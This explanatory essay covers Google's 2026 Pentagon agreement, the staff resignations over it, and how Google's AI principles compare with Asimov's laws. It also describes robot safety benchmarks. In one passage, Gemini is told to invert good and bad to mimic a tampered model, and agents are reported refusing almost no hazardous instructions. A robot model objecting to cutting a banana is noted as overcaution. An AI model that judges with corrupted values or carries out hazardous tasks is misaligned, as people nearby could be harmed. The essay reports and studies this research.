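- Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, said publicly that he was "ashamed" of the decision, and also resigned.
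- René Mayrhofer, a security leader, resigned in June. In eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'*, he complains that top management makes such decisions without any internal debate. He also objected to the energy use of AI models.
- Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London who worked on power grids, stopped working the day after the news, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she objected to Google's contracts with Israel as well.

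Turner's criticism goes beyond the AI Principles. Hassabis has said that the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind ruled out military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 DeepMind and several senior people, including Hassabis and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks the agreement appears to break that pledge. Selling a general model is arguably not support for any particular weapon, but that defense is weaker if Google has given up the right to object to one. Turner also believes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. This is a guess, as Turner partly acknowledges, and it may overestimate one executive's influence.

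Google's deletion of its promise on weapons probably weakened the employees' failed protest in 2026, since they could no longer cite it, but probably did not decide the outcome. The Maven protesters had no published promise to cite in 2018 either, and they won within months and got Google to write one.

The consequences of refusing had changed more. In 2018 Google could let one contract expire and lose fairly little. In 2026 it had seen the Pentagon try to cut off Anthropic for refusing, and it could point to competitors that had agreed. Google has not said publicly that it signed for fear of the same treatment, but any company with large government contracts would have noticed what happened to Anthropic. Google's leadership also seemed more willing to defend military work on its merits, telling staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military.

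Employees were also in a weaker position. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter, also named Nolan, that layoffs had made organising harder and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. The anonymous DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the agreement, because Google had never clearly told them. Turner learned of it at 11:45 at night from a group on the messaging app Signal. The Maven petition, by contrast, had gathered signatures for weeks while the contract was public and Google was still deciding whether to renew it. These accounts all come from critics of the deal, but they are consistent with the smaller number of signatures.

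The resignations have not changed Google's position. In August 2026, Hassabis gave up his post to become DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. At the time, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) listed the resignations over the Pentagon among Google's troubles, along with a delayed model and the loss of top researchers to rival laboratories.

Liguori did win a narrower concession. She had spoken out despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company. Breese reported that in early November a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce that clause against former employees who criticise it.

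## Whether the comparison with Asimov's laws holds

Whether Google's principles are a version of Asimov's laws depends on how the two sets of rules work. The press comparison rests on both being brief, public rules meant to stop intelligent machines from harming people. That description is roughly true, although Google also made promises about other things, such as scientific excellence. But rules with the same purpose can work quite differently, just as a speed limit and a car's brakes both help to prevent collisions without one being a version of the other.

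Most published criticism is of little help here because it concerns Asimov's laws as a model for real AI, and rarely the comparison with Google. In February 2018, four months before Pichai's post, The Next Web's *Are Asimov's Laws of Robotics still good enough in 2018?* reported that experts thought the laws did not apply to modern AI. The law professor Frank Pasquale, in *The New Laws of Robotics*, asks whether the laws would permit self-driving cars, which could prevent many thousands of deaths a year but put hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work. The answer depends on whether losing a job counts as harm. The science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer, in *On Laws of Robotics*, doubts there will ever be a general law against harming people, because the military pays for so much of the research. These may be good reasons not to rely on Asimov's laws, but Google could still have modelled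 its principles on them.

### Six features compared

| Feature | Three Laws | Google's 2018 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The robot | Google and its staff |
| How the rule takes effect | Part of the robot's brain | People read it and apply it |
| Conflicts between aims | Fixed ranking | Weighing, plus the exclusion list |
| Preventing harm | A duty to step in | No general duty |
| Obedience and self-preservation | One law for each | Human control, but nothing on self-preservation |
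| Who can change the rule | The manufacturer, with difficulty | Google, whenever it likes |

The most important difference is that Asimov's laws instruct the robots themselves, whereas Google's principles guide the company's decisions about what to build and sell. If the Maven software had followed the First Law, it would have had to work out how the Pentagon meant to use its labels, and stop labelling if someone might get hurt. Under Google's principles, a human reviewer considers that question before Google delivers the software.

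The rules also take effect differently. In Asimov's later stories, the laws are part of the mathematics of a robot's brain, so a robot cannot knowingly violate them, and one that discovers it has violated them by accident may break down permanently. Google's principles depend on employees, who can misread or ignore them.

The two sets of rules handle conflicts more similarly than the table suggests. In "Runaround", the story that introduced all three laws, engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch a vital material from a dangerous pool. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would put obedience above self-preservation and go in. But an engineer gave the order casually, and the manufacturer had strengthened Speedy's self-protection because the robot was expensive. The two laws balance, and Speedy runs in circles around the pool until one of the engineers puts himself in danger. Asimov's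 robots therefore weighed their laws against each other from the start, although Google's entry on weapons allowed no such weighing.

The First Law also requires a robot to rescue people. Google promised to "work to limit" abuse of its technology, but not to prevent harm it had no part in. Its reviewers considered the harm of not launching a product, which is a little like Asimov's clause on inaction, but only as one consideration among several.

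Google's objective on human control is the closest match to the Second Law's rule of obedience, since it required the company to keep people in charge, as the Second Law would. But Google's exclusion list mostly covers work the company should refuse, whereas a robot under the Second Law must accept every order that harms nobody. Google's principles have no counterpart to the Third Law.

The comparison is a poor description of how the rules work. It is most accurate about the handling of conflicts, which the June 2018 articles hardly discussed.

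### Surgery under both sets of rules

Read literally, Asimov's First Law forbids a surgical robot from cutting a patient open, because an incision is an injury. But it also forbids the robot from letting the patient die through inaction. The ranking of the laws cannot resolve this conflict, because both prohibitions belong to the same law.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use surgery to show why rules need exceptions. They had a language model look for cases where a rule fails and then amend the rule to cover them. For the First Law, the model added an exception for minimising harm, which could allow surgery. Asimov reached a similar position in "The Bicentennial Man", which includes a robot surgeon.

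A reviewer can reach an answer faster with Google's weighing test. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients would die without the operation and five would die with it. The benefits substantially exceed the risks, so the reviewer would probably approve the robot and ask for safeguards. The weapons entry does not rule the robot out, because its principal purpose is to heal.

However, the reviewer has only decided whether Google should make the robot. When the robot later meets a patient who is too frail for surgery, Google's principles affect what it does only if engineers have built them into the software as checks. The First Law applies to each patient, sometimes with bad results. If a patient tells the robot to stop, the duty to prevent harm overrides the order, so a robot that thinks the operation is necessary would have to carry on. Google's objective on human control would steer its engineers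 towards building a robot that stops.

### The case for the comparison

A defender of the comparison could say that this test takes the laws too literally, since most of Asimov's plots depend on the laws failing. In the novel *The Naked Sun*, the detective Elijah Baley points out that a robot can break the First Law without knowing it, because a murderer could divide a poisoning among several robots so that each does something harmless. The dispute over Google's part in Project Maven is similar. Both the First Law and the weapons entry can fail when people divide a harmful act into small enough steps. But many other rules against causing harm have this weakness, including ordinary laws against helping a criminal.

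"Little Lost Robot", from 1947, offers a better parallel. Robots at a military research station keep rushing to save people from doses of radiation that are safe for humans but destroy the robots. At the government's insistence, the manufacturer supplies robots whose First Law lacks the clause on inaction. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is alarmed because such a robot could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall. She also knows that the public would be furious to learn that such robots existed.

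In "Little Lost Robot", the company can change the rules and a government customer wants them changed. This resembles Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, which reportedly requires Google to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. The story is less like the February 2025 revision, in which Google changed a promise about its own conduct and did not alter a machine. It therefore supports comparing the two companies more than comparing their rules.

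Asimov's later Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three, forbids a robot to harm humanity or to let humanity come to harm. A robot may therefore injure one person to protect everyone else. Google's 2018 entry on "overall harm" allowed similar trade-offs. Both rules are hard to apply. In *Foundation and Earth*, the robot Daneel admits that "in practice, we could never decide" what injures humanity, because humanity is an abstraction. Google moved closer to the Zeroth Law in 2025, when it deleted the weapons entry and left weapons projects to a test that weighs benefits against risks.

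Asimov also gave the comparison some support. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, a news service of the American Institute of Physics, he wrote that a robot "should be engineered to meet certain safety standards", like any other machine. On this view, the laws are partly instructions to engineers, as was Google's objective on safety. Asimov later said that the laws apply to every tool, which should be safe to use, do its job unless that would harm the user, and stay intact. But a well-made rifle passes this test because it is safe for the person holding it, while Google's entry on weapons was meant to protect the person a weapon is pointed at.

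Two legal scholars have rewritten the laws of robotics for people. Pasquale proposes four, all addressed to those who build robots:

- Robots and AI should complement professionals, not replace them.
- They should not counterfeit humanity.
- They should not intensify "zero-sum arms races".
- They should always indicate who created, controls and owns them.

In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2016), Jack Balkin warns against the "homunculus fallacy", the belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside the machine. He thinks the law should deal with the people and organisations that use machines to exercise power over others. His first law gives operators special duties of good faith towards their customers and users. Under the second, other businesses still have duties to the public. Under the third, a business may not use its computing power to push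 the costs of its activities onto everyone else.

If "laws of robotics" can include rules like Balkin's and Pasquale's, then Google's principles belong in the same category, and the press had scholarly precedent for the label. But Balkin and Pasquale rejected Asimov's idea of addressing the laws to robots, whereas Threatpost and Engadget still wrote about rebellious robots. The two scholars also had public law in mind, while Google wrote and enforced its own rules. Balkin's third law would constrain Google in a way that the weighing test does not, because that test compares total benefits with total risks, regardless of who bears the risks.

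### The robot constitution

Google wrote rules for robots more than five years after the press compared its AI Principles to Asimov's laws. Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) introduced AutoRT, a system that sends robots around office buildings to gather training data. AutoRT's rules, called a Robot Constitution, were "in part inspired by" Asimov's laws.

In *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), a wheeled robot with one arm drives up to a table, and an AI model describes what its camera sees. A language model proposes tasks, such as wiping the table. The system then prompts a language model to check each task against the constitution and either reject it or choose how to carry it out, sometimes with a person controlling the arm. Over seven months, the fleet attempted tasks about 77,000 times in four buildings.

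The constitution starts with Asimov's laws, but Ahn and colleagues made two changes. They removed the clause on inaction, as the manufacturer does in "Little Lost Robot", because their robots could do so little. They also put self-preservation above obedience, since people were more likely to ask for something that would damage a robot than the other way round. Calvin's worry about falling weights hardly arises, because another rule forbids the robot to lift anything heavier than a book. Other rules forbid tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment. In the examples given to the model, picking up a person breaks the rule against injury, and peeling a banana breaks a rule against tasks that need two arms.

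The rules helped, but not enough to rely on. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsafe or impossible. The model rejected 17 of these, and the people controlling the robots rejected the other 14. Ahn and colleagues also set up scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Without the constitution, only 9 of 50 proposed tasks were safe and feasible. When the model used the constitution both to propose and to check tasks, 25 of the 30 that passed were acceptable. Since the researchers added or removed the whole constitution at once, their results do not show how much Asimov's laws contributed, though the specific rules about knives and weight probably did more.

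The robots also had safeguards that did not depend on a model following instructions. They stopped if the force on their joints passed a limit. A supervisor with access to an off switch kept them in sight unless staff had fenced off the area, and staff removed dangerous objects in advance. Google DeepMind said that prompting "alone cannot guarantee safety".

### Asimov's laws as a prompt

In 2009, some roboticists explained they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws are in English and nobody knew how to turn them into code. Language models removed this obstacle, and in March 2025 Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well the laws work as written instructions.

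Their ASIMOV benchmark is a set of questions about whether an instruction is desirable in a given situation. The researchers based the questions on photographs of homes and offices, reports of injuries treated in American hospitals, and science-fiction plots. For the photographs, one model suggested a hazard to add, such as a chainsaw on a table, and another edited the picture. A model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene. People supplied 1,140 labels for the evaluation questions.

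The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a set of rules, asked whether each instruction violated them, and compared its answers with the human labels. To imitate a model that someone has tampered with, they then repeated the test after telling Gemini to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its rules strictly.

| Rules in the prompt | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to invert good and bad |
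|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Best generated set | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The first row is not a fair baseline. Because there were no rules to violate, the researchers had to ask the model whether the instruction was undesirable, so the order to invert good and bad applied directly to the answer. A model that obeyed perfectly would have scored about 16%. The 33.6% is therefore little evidence of how much the Three Laws protect a model. In the normal test, the laws' advantage is 1.5 percentage points, and it is not consistent. On the questions based on injuries, the laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%.

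The gap between the Three Laws and the best generated set is more informative, because the model answered the same question in both cases. The gap is small in the normal test and nearly 16 points in the inverted one. Sermanet and colleagues think that specific rules leave a corrupted model less room for interpretation. "Do not exit the fenced area" means much the same to a good robot and a bad one, while the meaning of "harm" depends on the robot's values. But the best set has 128 rules and nearly 300,000 characters, which is too long for most people to review and slow for a robot to process. A set of 32 rules with about 12,500 characters averaged within two points of it across the two tests.

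Ten rounds of amendments to the Three Laws, of the kind that might permit surgery, lowered agreement to 81.5% in the normal test and 54.0% in the inverted one. The amended text may handle hard cases better, but it also gives a model more exceptions to misapply. Detailed rules also cause problems. In a live demonstration, a model with a generated constitution objected to cutting a banana on the grounds that the fruit was fragile.

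The benchmark measures whether a model judges an instruction as people do, and a model could pass without controlling a robot safely. AGENTSAFE, a separate test from 2025, groups 8,100 hazardous instructions by Asimov's Three Laws. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), even models that perceived their surroundings well refused almost none of the instructions.

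Google DeepMind's newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing behaviour. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced it on 30 July 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether an AI agent controlling a robot refuses tasks that break operating limits, stops when hardware fails or a person comes too close, avoids tasks the robot probably cannot do, and asks for human help when instructions are unclear. The benchmark keeps little of Asimov's scheme, although The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* called its name "on the nose". A robot that asks for help when stuck would not have circled the pool like Speedy, and the benchmark does not rank laws.

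Google still does not treat a model's judgment as sufficient protection. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the feature for stopping a robot when people enter its working area "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, says that a good result on ASIMOV-Agentic does not settle what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site, which the people responsible for the site have to decide.
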